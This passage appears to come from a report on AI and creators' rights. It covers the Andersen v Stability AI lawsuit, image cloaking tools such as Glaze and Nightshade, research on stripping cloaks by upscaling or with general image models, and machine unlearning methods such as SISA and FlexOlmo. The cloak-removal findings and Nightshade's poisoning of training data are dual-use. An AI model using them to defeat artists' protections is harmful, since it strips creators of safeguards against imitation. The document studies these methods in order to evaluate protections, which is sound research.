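Lemley and Cooper say that market dilution "is not the law". They cite a case in which Sony lost to the maker of software that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. The court accepted that a copyright owner may lose some sales to a legitimate competitor. The disagreement matters most to creators whose style a model can imitate. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers often preferred a fine-tuned model's imitations to those of trained writers. This suggests that such competition is possible, but the study did not measure lost sales. Even if courts accept the market dilution theory, it can only defeat a defence to a claim of copying, and does not give creators a right to their style.

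### Andersen v Stability AI

Sarah Andersen and other visual artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway AI. *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) describes the case as the first copyright lawsuit against generative AI companies. According to *Andersen v. Stability AI*, by the law firm BakerHostetler, the artists allege copyright infringement, false endorsement and imitation of their trade dress, the distinctive look by which customers recognise who made something.

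In 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed the claim that the model was an infringing derivative work. In August 2024, he let the artists proceed with revised claims that the model is itself an infringing copy and that distributing it amounts to distributing their works. JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, reports that both claims depend on whether the systems contain the artists' protected works in some form.

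The trial had been due to begin in September 2026. At Andersen's request, the judge postponed the summary judgment hearing to 17 February 2027. That hearing will consider whether to decide the claims without a trial and, according to a March 2026 schedule in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026), whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger group.

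The artists' complaint quotes a 2022 remark by Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, that the company had squeezed 100 terabytes of data, or 2 billion images, into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. On his figures, that is one or two bytes per image, so the remark does not prove that the file contains any particular drawing. The artists will need evidence about their own works. Published research offers little, because most of the pictures that researchers have extracted from Stable Diffusion are photographs of people and products. Convincing imitations of the artists' styles would not prove that the file contains their drawings either, since a model can learn a style from fans' pictures as well as from the artist's own.

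## Cloaking images against style imitation

Copyright does not protect a style, and lawsuits over training take years, so some artists try to interfere with the training. Cloaking means making small changes to a picture before posting it, so that a model trained on the picture learns the wrong style. The best-known cloaking tool is Glaze, which computer scientists at the University of Chicago released as a free program in March 2023. They developed it with professional artists, including Karla Ortiz, who is suing Stability AI with other artists.

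Cloaking is appealing partly because it does not depend on the goodwill of whoever collects the picture. Cara, the photographer Zhang Jingna's social platform for artists, carries tags that ask AI companies not to use its images. Nanda (2026), in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats*, reports that AI scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, still targeted Cara three times in August 2026.

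### How Glaze works

Earlier tools cloaked photographs of faces so that face-recognition systems would learn the wrong features (the numbers a model computes from a picture) for a person. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) found in *Glaze* that these cloaks do not stop style imitation. A face-recognition model only has to tell people apart, so its features mostly describe identity. An image generator must be able to rebuild the whole picture, so its features also record objects, positions and colours. A cloak that changes all of these at once has much of its effect on things other than style.

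Ideally, a cloak would change only the features that carry style, but nobody has a mathematical definition of style that would pick them out. Glaze avoids the problem by comparing the artwork with a restyled copy of itself, since the two pictures differ in little else:

1. **Choose a target style.** The program averages the features of the artist's works and measures how far they are from the averages for a large set of other styles, 1,119 in the experiments. It keeps the styles whose distance falls between the 50th and 75th percentiles and picks one at random. The target is therefore clearly different from the artist's own style, though not the most extreme option.
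2. **Restyle the artwork.** An image generator redraws the picture in the target style and keeps the subject and layout.
3. **Search for the cloak.** The program looks for a small change to the original that moves its features towards those of the restyled version.

Shan and colleagues write the last step as

minimise over δ: Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p.

Here x is the original artwork, T is the target style and Ω(x, T) is x restyled in T. Φ is the feature extractor, the network that turns a picture into features. In Stable Diffusion, Φ is the encoder that compresses an image. The cloak is δ, so x + δ is the picture the artist posts. Dist is the distance between two sets of features, |δ| is how visible the change is, and p is the limit on that visibility.

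The program solves a slightly different version that turns the limit into a penalty:

‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0).

The first term is the squared distance between the features. The second is zero while the change stays within the limit, and α sets the weight of the penalty for exceeding it. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, based on a neural network's responses to them. It matches human judgement better than a count of changed pixels, and a value of 0 means the pictures are identical.

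A simplified example with only two features, content and style, shows why the restyled copy matters. Suppose the original has content 5 and style 1, and its restyled copy has content 5 and style 9. A cloak that moves the features by 2 towards the copy changes the style by 2 and does not change the content. If the program aimed instead at an unrelated picture with content 11 and style 9, a cloak of the same strength would change the style by only 1.6 and the content by 1.2.

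Shan and colleagues argue that a cloak can disrupt imitation even if it only slightly shifts what a generator learns. A generator's output changes continuously, so any shift shows up as a blend of the artist's style and the target style, whereas a face-recognition system picks one name from a list and may still pick the right one for a slightly altered photograph. An imitation also has to be good to be useful, and traces of Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes would spoil a realist portrait. Making a cloak took just over a minute on a graphics card and about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

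### Nightshade, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

Nightshade, a second tool from the Glaze team, alters pictures so that models trained on enough of them learn the wrong meaning for a word. A picture captioned "dog" might still look like a dog to a person but have the features of a cat to a model. The resulting error affects everyone who uses "dog" in a prompt. Nightshade is a deterrent to companies that scrape pictures in bulk, whereas Glaze protects one artist against people who fine-tune a model on their work. *Nightshade* (2023) suggests that such tools could encourage companies to negotiate licences for their training data.

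Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* that Mist, like Glaze, targets the encoder, so that the compressed version of a cloaked picture expands into a picture in another style.

Anti-DreamBooth works on the part of the model that predicts the noise. Fine-tuning tries to lower the squared error of that prediction, and the cloak raises it:

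maximise over δ: the average of ‖ε − predicted ε‖² on the cloaked picture.

Cloaks are difficult to design because fine-tuning changes the model and so changes which cloaks work. *RAPID* (2026), which adapts the method to protect an image service, alternates between training a stand-in model on the current cloaked pictures and adjusting the cloaks to raise that model's error. Anti-DreamBooth was designed to prevent fake pictures of people, but Hönig and colleagues found that it also disrupts style imitation.

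### Glaze's own evaluation

Shan and colleagues argue that only artists can reliably judge whether someone has imitated a style, so they relied mainly on artists' ratings. Their first survey had 1,156 artists, and 151 of them took a longer second survey that covered the harder cases.

Four professional artists supplied 26 to 34 unpublished works each, and the researchers added 30 works by each of 195 historical artists from WikiArt. The researchers fine-tuned image models, chiefly Stable Diffusion 2.1, on 80 per cent of an artist's works, then generated new pictures from captions of the rest. Participating artists rated the results for the four professionals and nine of the historical artists. Each participant saw four imitations beside four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The success rate is the share of ratings in the top two categories.

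| Test | Share of artists who judged the protection successful |
|---|---|
| No cloak | 4–5% |
| All of the artist's works cloaked | 93–94% |
| Cloaked works uploaded to a commercial imitation service | about 92% |
| Imitator's model uses a different encoder from the cloaking tool | over 90% |
| Only a quarter of the artist's works cloaked | 87.2% |
| Imitator trains the model to resist cloaks | over 88% |
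| Imitator degrades the cloaked pictures before training, for example by compression | over 87% |
| Imitator also repairs the resulting imitations | over 85% |

These rates are high, and the row without cloaks shows that the artists did not simply judge every case a success. But the measure counts any failed imitation as protection, whatever the cause. With a weaker image model, DALL·E-mega, raters judged the protection successful about 30 per cent of the time, although nobody had cloaked the pictures. Several of the countermeasures also made the imitations worse, so the last three rows partly measure lost picture quality.

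Shan and colleagues defend this by arguing that a poor imitation is of little use to an imitator. That is reasonable for the methods they tried, but the result depends on how well the imitator repairs the damage. The raters also knew that they were judging a protection tool, and most were recruited through the professional networks of artists who had helped develop it.

In the survey, more than 92 per cent of artists were willing to post pictures cloaked with a visibility limit of 0.05, the setting used in the tests. About a third were still willing at 0.2, where the changes are plain to see. Raising the limit to 0.2 only increased the cloak's effectiveness from 93.3 to 96.1 per cent.

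### Tests with ordinary image processing

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against an imitator with modest skills and no special tools. They chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones whose work was unlikely to be common in the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They cloaked 18 pictures by each artist at the strongest settings and fine-tuned the model on them. They tried four ways to get round the cloaks. Three only process the pictures before training, using ready-made tools such as upscalers, which enlarge a picture and fill in the detail.

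Their raters were paid online workers, who saw two pictures from the same prompt. One came from a model fine-tuned on cloaked art, and the other from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's uncloaked art. Five raters judged each pair for quality and for closeness to the artist's style. For each artist,

success rate = judgements that preferred the imitation from cloaked art / all judgements.

A rate of 50 per cent means the cloak made no difference, and a rate near zero means it worked almost every time.

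Glaze lost much of its effect, without any attempt to remove the cloak, when Hönig and colleagues used a popular fine-tuning script that differed slightly from the one in Glaze's own evaluation. Raters preferred the imitation from cloaked art to the one from uncloaked art 30 per cent of the time. Shan and colleagues' results would predict 10 per cent at most, because a rater has reason to prefer the imitation from cloaked art only if it succeeded, which happened in 6 per cent of cases in their tests, or if the imitation from uncloaked art failed, which happened in 4 per cent.

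Upscaling was the most effective of the four methods, with a median success rate above 40 per cent against each of the three tools. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2 per cent) and contemporary ones (43.5 per cent). When the researchers took the best of the four results for each prompt, the imitations from cloaked art beat those from uncloaked art. This comparison allowed four attempts with cloaked art and only one with uncloaked art, but a real imitator can also try several methods and keep the best picture.

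Protection varied widely between artists. The cloaks worked best for artists whose style the model imitated badly even from uncloaked pictures, so some of the apparent protection came from the model's limitations.

The study was small, and its raters were not artists. Hönig and colleagues approached artists, but most were reluctant to take part in a study that exposed weaknesses in the tools. The researchers argue that ordinary viewers' judgements matter too, because these viewers are potential customers. The direct comparison is still a better test of whether a cloak survives than a rating of "protection", because both pictures come from the same fine-tuning procedure and prompt.

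### The Glaze team's reply

Hönig and colleagues shared their results with the developers before publishing them. The Glaze team released version 2.1, with changes meant to resist upscaling. In a published reply, the team confirmed that the method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, but said it often degraded the pictures badly, especially faces, textured art and high-contrast work.

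The explanation is plausible because upscaling replaces much of a picture with detail generated by the model, which destroys brushwork along with the cloak. An artist who paints heavy textures should therefore be better protected than one who works in flat colours. The team later added that the original researchers' code produced better pictures than the team's own version had, which weakens the claim about quality. The ratings also weaken it, because Hönig and colleagues asked about quality and style separately and got very similar answers.

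According to the Glaze website, the tool's changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Glaze also does little for styles that base models have already learned, such as Impressionism or popular kinds of anime. A cartoonist with a common style may therefore get a more visible cloak and less protection.

There is less evidence for version 2.1 than against version 1. The reply offers sample pictures but no ratings. *GLEAN* (2024) reports promising results from a cloak-removal method trained on images cloaked with version 2.1. For the current release, version 2.2, Glaze's home page mentions support for new graphics cards but no further defence.

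The two groups also disagree about whether imperfect tools are worth releasing. Hönig and colleagues warn that an ineffective cloak may persuade artists to post pictures they would otherwise have kept back. The Glaze team answers that security tools such as virus scanners and spam filters are useful though imperfect, and that artists know this and will update their cloaks as attacks appear. The team states on its website that Glaze "is not a permanent solution against AI mimicry".

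Unlike an update to a virus scanner, which protects the whole computer from then on, an update to Glaze protects only pictures that nobody has copied yet.

### Detecting and stripping cloaks

Cloaking tools must be easy to get for artists to use them, so researchers can also make and study as many cloaked pictures as they like. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such pictures to build a system that detects cloaked pictures, estimates the cloak and removes it. It flagged 99.98 per cent of Nightshade images and no uncloaked ones. The researchers also report that it works on Glaze and that a single model can recognise several kinds of cloak.

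*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains why such accurate detection is possible. Existing tools make changes that are more regular than the pictures they alter, so the cloaks have a recognisable structure even when a viewer cannot see it. To make cloaks harder to detect, the paper suggests varying them more from one part of the picture to another.

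Detection alone might not hurt artists. To protect its model, a company could use a detector to leave cloaked pictures out of its training data, which is what many of the artists want. But if a system can also remove the cloak, the company can train on the pictures.

According to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, and the researchers published the weakness to prompt better tools. The LightShed project's website offers the code only on request and for research. This keeps the code from most casual imitators, but someone with enough skill could build a similar tool from the published description.

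LightShed may also be less general than its developers suggest. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues tested it on Mist in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…* (2026). In more than 85 per cent of comparisons, their participants judged pictures made from uncloaked originals better than those made from pictures that LightShed had cleaned.

Pleimling and colleagues' main finding is that imitators do not need a specialised tool to remove protection from images. General-purpose image models, which people already use to edit photographs, removed several kinds of protection, including Mist, and usually did better than purpose-built methods. More capable models removed more of the protection.

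Their evidence on artistic style is limited. One test used 19 cloaked paintings by Van Gogh, whose style base models can already imitate. The other used photographs of cats, and participants did not significantly prefer pictures made from uncloaked photographs to those made from cloaked, uncleaned ones, so there may have been little protection to remove. The result agrees with Hönig and colleagues' larger comparison, though, and the researchers also found it hard to build protections that resist the method. When they included the removal step in a face-protection tool's search for a cloak, only 17 per cent of the pictures stayed protected. A similar attempt with a tool for tracing images failed completely.

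### Why the artist moves first

Hönig and colleagues argue that cloaking tools in general share these weaknesses because the artist has to act first. The artist chooses a cloak once, when posting the picture. The imitator then chooses how to process the picture and which model to train, with full knowledge of the cloaking tool, and can wait for a better method. A published cloak therefore protects a picture only as well as it resists the most effective method available, and this protection can only fall as new methods appear.

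A new version of Glaze does not protect old copies of a picture. An artist can cloak the picture again and upload the new file, but the earlier one may survive in an internet archive or on someone's hard drive. Suppose an illustrator posts 100 pictures over three years, always using the latest version of Glaze. An imitator who needs 18 pictures, the number Hönig and colleagues used, can take all of them from the period with the weakest cloak.

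Pictures from before Glaze existed are even easier to imitate. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that imitators can copy established artists from older works alone. Their figure of 87.2 per cent for a quarter-cloaked collection applies when the imitator trains on both the cloaked and uncloaked pictures, but someone who knows that Glaze came out in March 2023 can leave out everything posted later.

Even an imitator who uses everything will find few cloaked pictures at first. If an artist already has M pictures online and adds Y cloaked ones each year, the cloaked share after t years is

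Yt / (M + Yt).

An artist who each year adds cloaked pictures equal to a quarter of their existing total would have 20 per cent of their work cloaked after one year and 25 per cent after 16 months. More than 40 per cent of the surveyed artists who already had work online expected to add pictures faster than this. More than 81 per cent of the artists also said that their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less worried about theft of an old style.

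Artists must cloak their work before they know how others will try to remove the cloak. This would matter less if removal always ruined the picture. The Glaze team's argument about textured art depends on that assumption, which may hold today for some artists. But Pleimling and colleagues found that removal improves as general image models improve, and companies improve those models for reasons unrelated to cloaking. An artist cannot know how well a model released in two years will restore the brushwork.

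### Newer cloaks and harder artworks

*How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (November 2026) compares six newer cloaking methods, not including Glaze, on 300 artworks that range from historical paintings to modern digital art. The researchers cloaked each artwork at nine strengths and trained a LoRA adapter for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on that picture alone. Their protection score is 0 if the cloak makes no difference to the imitation and 1 if the adapter imitates the style no better than the base model does without it. Five people chose the passing score, at which about half of the generated pictures had lost the style or were too distorted to use.

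The same cloak protected some artworks well and others hardly at all. The differences between artworks were 1.6 to 1.9 times as large as those between repeated training runs, and artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. An artist therefore can't learn much from an average success rate about how well a cloak will protect a particular picture.

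PATINA addresses this by making a quick trial cloak, predicting how well each method and strength would protect the artwork, and picking the weakest combination likely to pass. The table uses CSD, the style-similarity measure, to compare PATINA with applying one method and strength to every picture, as current tools do.

| | Same cloak settings for every artwork | PATINA |
|---|---|---|
| Artworks that failed, at an average visibility of 0.15 | 17.8% | 3.8% |
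| Failures among the hardest quarter | 48.4% | 3.0% |
| Average visibility needed for 90% to pass | 0.225 | 0.110 |

The improvement is large, but these cloaks are more visible than Glaze's. If the two studies calculated LPIPS the same way, an average of 0.15 is three times the limit that most artists in the Glaze survey accepted.

Upscaling also defeats much of the protection. After it, only 54 per cent of the artworks passed with the best single method at its maximum strength. PATINA's warning is more useful here. It flagged 48 per cent of the artworks as ones no method would protect, and 33 per cent of those passed even at the maximum strength, compared with 74 per cent of the others. An illustrator who sees the warning can post a smaller version or nothing at all, which partly answers Hönig and colleagues' complaint that artists had no way to check how vulnerable they were. However, the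 prediction covers only the kinds of processing that the researchers trained it on, so a new removal method could make a reassuring result wrong.

It is unclear whether any of this carries over to current image models. The researchers checked some results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but they note that newer models such as FLUX and Qwen-Image use a different kind of network. They add that nobody yet knows whether cloaks designed for those models behave the same way.

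### Models that need only a reference image

Glaze's developers designed it to disrupt fine-tuning, but image editors that work from a reference picture don't need fine-tuning. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) found in *VETO* that earlier protections against editing work poorly against these editors unless they alter the picture enough to spoil it.

Their own cloak interferes with the model's attention to the reference picture. It spreads the attention out, so that the model has trouble picking out particular details. The search maximises

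−Σ A log A,

where the A values are the attention weights between the reference and the new picture. The sum is larger when many parts get a moderate weight than when a few parts get most of it. The artist does not need to guess what an imitator will ask for, because the search uses an empty instruction.

The cloak worked well on FLUX.2, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. Human judges found that it cut the success rate for putting a person or object from a photograph into a new scene from 89 to 7 per cent. The best earlier method that targets attention cut it only to 51 per cent. The cloak changed the picture only slightly, with an LPIPS of about 0.05. FIBO-Edit, a smaller editor, was harder to disrupt. The success rate for changes within the original scene fell from 86 to 13 per cent, but only with a much more visible cloak, with an LPIPS of 0.27.

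These results concern people, objects and scenes. An edit failed if, for example, the person was no longer recognisable, which doesn't show whether a new picture would carry over an illustrator's line and palette. Style may be harder to hide from such a model, because the model can learn something about it from any part of the picture. Making the cloak also requires the editor's weights. It still worked on fine-tuned versions of the same editor, but Grebe and colleagues tested only open-weight models. There is therefore little evidence that a cloak will stop a hosted chatbot from imitating an illustrator's style when someone uploads one of her drawings and asks for more like it.

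Other researchers want to move the protection into the model. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) argues that a cloak offers limited guarantees once an imitator controls the weights, since the imitator can adapt the encoder to ignore it. It describes GuardDoor, which trains the encoder to turn any marked picture into a fixed pattern, so that the model cannot edit the picture faithfully. This lets the developer, and not just the imitator, change the model after artists have posted their work. But it needs the developer's cooperation, and Grebe and colleagues point out that an imitator can use a model without the safeguard.

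### Whether partial protection deters casual imitators

A cloak that a determined imitator can remove might still discourage someone who downloads a few pictures and runs a standard script. Some evidence supports this. When Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze without any countermeasure, raters preferred the imitation from uncloaked art 70 per cent of the time. Against the six newer methods, most artworks passed the threshold when the imitator did nothing to the pictures. Someone who does not notice the cloak, or gives up when the results look wrong, will get a worse imitation.

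That extra effort has shrunk, though. In 2023 an imitator had to know of suitable processing tools and combine them. By February 2026, Pleimling and colleagues were getting similar results from ordinary image models that require no technical skill. Casual imitators are also the most likely to use a hosted service with a reference image, which Glaze was never meant to protect against. A filter on the service may do more to stop them than a cloak. According to the University of Cambridge, OpenAI announced safeguards in 2025 that block some requests for the styles of living artists.

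Sharing weakens the deterrent further, because one successful imitator can publish a style adapter for everyone else to use. If ten people try to imitate an illustrator and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting past the cloak, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

Partial protection is therefore more useful to artists whom few people are trying to imitate than to popular ones. Its value also depends on what the artist would do without it. An illustrator who has to post her portfolio to get commissions loses only a few minutes and a little picture quality by cloaking it, and may stop some careless imitators. An illustrator who would otherwise keep her best work offline, or post it at low resolution, could end up worse off if she trusts the cloak. Both kinds of artist are common. Of the surveyed artists who post their work online, 53 per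 cent expected to reduce or remove it, or had already done so, and more than half of those thought this would seriously affect their careers.

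## What a request to unlearn a creator's work asks for

Cloaking protects a picture only if the artist does it before anyone copies the picture. Once a model has trained on the picture, she can only ask the developer to undo the training, which researchers call unlearning. Interest in the idea grew from around 2016, when the European Union adopted a law giving people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Creators have since made similar demands about their works.

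Suppose a novelist writes to an AI company and asks it to remove her books. She could mean at least five things:

| What she wants | What would achieve it | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| The files deleted | Deleting the books from the stored training data | Everything the finished model learned from them |
| Their influence on the weights undone | Training again without the books | Whatever the model learns about them from other people's texts |
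| Stored passages taken out | Training again without the books or any text that repeats them | Her style, characters and plots |
| Similar outputs stopped | Filters, or changes that make the model unlikely to produce such outputs | Stored passages in the weights |
| Imitation of her style stopped | Refusing prompts that name her and blocking outputs that resemble her style | Imitations by users who describe the style or upload a sample |

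Every book in the training data shifts the weights slightly, but models memorise long passages from only a few. Any author could therefore ask for their book's influence to be undone, while removing stored passages matters mainly to authors whose books the model can reproduce. The Munich order against OpenAI covers both the lyrics stored in the model and those in its answers.

### Removal and suppression

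*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes removal from suppression. Nobody can find one book in a model's weights and delete it, so in practice removal means training a new model on data that leaves the book out. Suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely, either by editing the finished model or by adding filters around it.

Removing a work does not guarantee that the model will stop producing something like it. Cooper and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated terms. The training set had no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs, some probably from visits to Disney World. When prompted with "Mickey Mouse", the model still drew a recognisable Mickey. If an illustrator's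 character appears on T-shirts and in fans' photographs, deleting her drawings might not stop a model from reproducing the character either.

Suppressing a model's outputs can leave the work in its weights. A filter also has to recognise what it blocks, so a company may have to keep a creator's works in order to block copies of them. For example, an operator that wants to stop its system from showing Spiderman probably needs a filter trained on pictures of Spiderman. A novelist's requests to delete her files and to block similar outputs may therefore conflict.

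The legal standard of substantial similarity is also hard to build into a filter, because no formula can determine it for every kind of work. A filter broad enough to catch most infringing pictures of Spiderman would also block parodies, which the law often permits, and other superheroes in red and blue. None of the unlearning methods that Cooper and colleagues examined can distinguish permitted uses from infringing ones.

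Removal can therefore satisfy a request about files or influence, and suppression can partly satisfy one about outputs. Neither fully satisfies a request about style, which a model can also pick up from fans' drawings or an uploaded picture.

### From the request to a changed model

The developer first has to find the works. Training collections are rarely organised by creator, so a search for an artist's full name can miss pictures captioned with only a surname or an online handle. Deduplication methods can find cropped or lightly edited copies, but a long quotation in a review, a translation or a fan's imitation is harder to find. Liu and colleagues found that a model can still memorise a passage from near-copies that remain in the training data.

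The developer then has to decide which of these items the request covers. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Spiderman. If the developer left out only the copyrighted images, a model could still learn the character from photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Leaving out everything connected with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also remove much that is unrelated to Spiderman. For a living illustrator, the difficult cases include a fan's drawing in her style, which is the fan's own work, and a critic's article that reproduces one of her pictures. No technical rule determines where to draw the boundary, so two developers could honour the same request with very different deletions.

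Retraining a model is expensive, often prohibitively so for the largest ones. A developer can reduce the cost by collecting many requests and retraining once, but creators then have to wait.

A corrected version does not change copies of the weights that people have already downloaded, or models that others have fine-tuned from those copies. The developer also cannot make the people using these models keep a filter. The Swiss developers of Apertus, an open model, partly address this by requiring people to register before downloading it, which lets the developers send updates to those who run the model (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). They can announce a corrected version this way but cannot make anyone install it.

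Finally, the creator will want proof that the work has been removed, but inspecting the model's weights cannot provide it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that models trained on the same data can have different weights, because training software processes the data in a random order, and that models trained on different data can have the same weights. The evidence has to come from the training procedure, so the creator must trust the developer's records or have someone audit them. Testing the model's outputs provides even weaker evidence, because failing to extract a work does not show that it is absent.

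Retrained models are also poor evidence in court. A company might train a second model without an artist's picture, show that it produces much the same output, and argue that the picture was not the cause. Cooper and colleagues reject this argument because copies of the picture, or works based on it, may remain in the data. They also criticise the opposite argument, in which the artist claims that the picture mattered because the second model's output looks different. Two models trained on identical data can give different outputs for the same prompt, so a difference alone does not prove the claim.

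Given these limits, they suggest that judges and regulators ask whether a developer took reasonable steps rather than whether the result is perfect. This standard is realistic, but it requires only effort, and a creator may have wanted a guarantee.

### Exact unlearning

Some methods do give a guarantee about influence. Bourtoule and colleagues compare training on everything and then unlearning a work with training on a collection that never included it. The unlearning is exact if, for every set A of possible finished models,

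P(training with the work, then unlearning it, gives a model in A) = P(training without the work gives a model in A).

The differentially private adapter training described earlier does not meet this standard, because it limits each example's effect without eliminating it. If no example had any effect, the model would learn nothing.

Retraining from scratch meets the standard by definition. To make it cheaper, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

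1. **Sharding.** The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and puts each work in only one of them.
2. **Isolation.** The developer trains a separate model on each shard, and the models share nothing while they learn.
3. **Slicing.** Within a shard, the model trains on one slice of the data, then on two slices, and so on, and the software saves the weights before adding each new slice.
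4. **Aggregation.** When someone uses the system, all the models answer, and the software combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

To unlearn a work, the developer retrains only the model trained on the shard that contained it, starting from the last weights saved before that work's slice was added to training. Slicing reduces the expected retraining for a single request by at most a third, so most of the saving comes from sharding.

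The saving depends on how the creator's works are spread. With S shards, the chance that one randomly placed work misses a particular shard is 1 − 1/S. The chance that K works all miss it is (1 − 1/S)ᴷ, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ).

If 10 works are spread at random across 20 shards, each shard has a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing none of them, so about 8 shards will need retraining.

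| Works to unlearn | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of a full training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10, scattered | 8.0 | 40% |
| 60, scattered | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100, scattered | 19.9 | 99% |
| 100, all in one shard | 1 | 5% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time beyond about three requests per shard. With 20 shards, that is the 60-work row of the table. The table assumes that the developer handles all the works together. If 100 requests arrived separately and the developer retrained one shard for each, the retraining would add up to about five full training runs.

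Removing a single work can require as much retraining as removing a hundred if its copies are scattered across shards. If an illustrator's print appears 400 times in the training data and the developer distributes the copies at random, all 20 shards will almost certainly contain it. To avoid this, the developer would have to find the near-duplicates before dividing the data and keep each group in one shard.

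Keeping all of a creator's work in one shard requires the least retraining when that creator asks for deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly suggest putting data from people who are likely to ask for deletion into small shards of their own, but warn that this may make a model's predictions less fair. For creators, the equivalent problem could be lower quality. If all the living novelists likely to object were in one shard, the other 19 models would have learned very little from contemporary fiction. Those models might still have been trained on reviews that quote the novels, since a shard isolates only the files placed in it.

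The method also makes models less accurate, because each is trained on less data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested it with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On shopping records, it handled 8 requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the top five predictions fell by 19.45 percentage points.

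In a further test, every shard's model started from the same pretrained base. With 10 shards, the loss on that measure shrank to less than 1 point. But the guarantee doesn't cover the base, so retraining a shard wouldn't help a creator whose work was in the base's training data.

All of these experiments used models that sort data into categories, where a vote among 20 models is easy to take. A chatbot using this method would have to run 20 language models for every word it produced. If each were as large as the original model, it would have 20 times as much capacity for each work in its shard and might memorise more of them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning research, describes a dilemma that gets worse with scale, in which more shards reduce the computation needed for each request but leave more models to train and maintain. A developer also has to choose sharding before training begins,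 so it is too late for Llama 3 and other existing models.

### Modules that a data owner can withdraw

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities have adapted the idea to language models. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, begin with a public model of 7 billion weights trained on general web text. Each data owner takes a copy, keeps the public weights fixed, and trains an extra module on their own data, which never leaves their computers. The project then combines the modules with the public model. For each token, a component called a router chooses a few modules and decides how much weight to give each:

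output(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) × Mᵢ(x).

Here Mᵢ(x) is the output of module i, wᵢ(x) is its weight, and the sum covers the modules the router chose. An owner withdraws by having module Mᵢ and its router entry deleted. The model needs no further training, and the owner's dataset no longer influences it.

Shi and colleagues measured how much this arrangement reduces performance on 24 language tasks, using web text and three other datasets of mathematics, code and educational text. The jointly trained models in the table have the same modular design but learned from all the data at once, so nobody can withdraw their data from them.

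| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, modules trained separately | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation but half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, same data but twice the computation | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo, which lets owners withdraw their data, scored 3.7 points lower than the better of the jointly trained models on the same data, although that model used twice the computation. With equal computation, separate modules scored slightly higher than joint training. The scores come from samples of only 100 questions per task, so the smaller gap may be due to chance. FlexOlmo also takes more computation to run, because the full version, with seven owners' modules, uses 20 billion weights at a time, compared with 7 billion for the public model.

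When the researchers removed the module trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about as good at most other things. This is close to an ideal withdrawal for a news publisher, but the guarantee covers only the dataset used to train the module. A web page in the public data that quotes a news story would still influence the model.

A module can leak some of its training text while it is in use. Shi and colleagues prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, 10 times per document, and counted a document as extracted if any output matched it almost exactly. The model with the mathematics module reproduced 0.7 per cent of the documents, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model that had never seen the data. Owners who publish a module therefore also make a little of their text recoverable, and they cannot withdraw copies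 that others have downloaded.

An individual creator's collection is too small for a module like these. Each owner in the experiment trained on 50 billion tokens. Ten novels of 100,000 words come to about 1.4 million tokens, so supplying one module without repeating any text would take more than 35,000 novelists with that output. The method is a better fit for publishers and rights societies, but an author could then withdraw her work only if the group retrained its module without it.

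Newer work aims to get the modules from a single training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that two such methods produced models with nearly the same abilities as models trained without the data in question. Training models without the data normally takes a separate full run for each combination of data. The reported result concerns the models' abilities, so it does not show that they retain no passage of a particular book.

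### Opting out before training

The simplest way to keep a work out of the weights is to leave it out of the training data. European law lets creators ask for this. The text and data mining exception that came up in the Munich case rests on Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, and it does not cover works that the rights holder has expressly reserved, for example in machine-readable form. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

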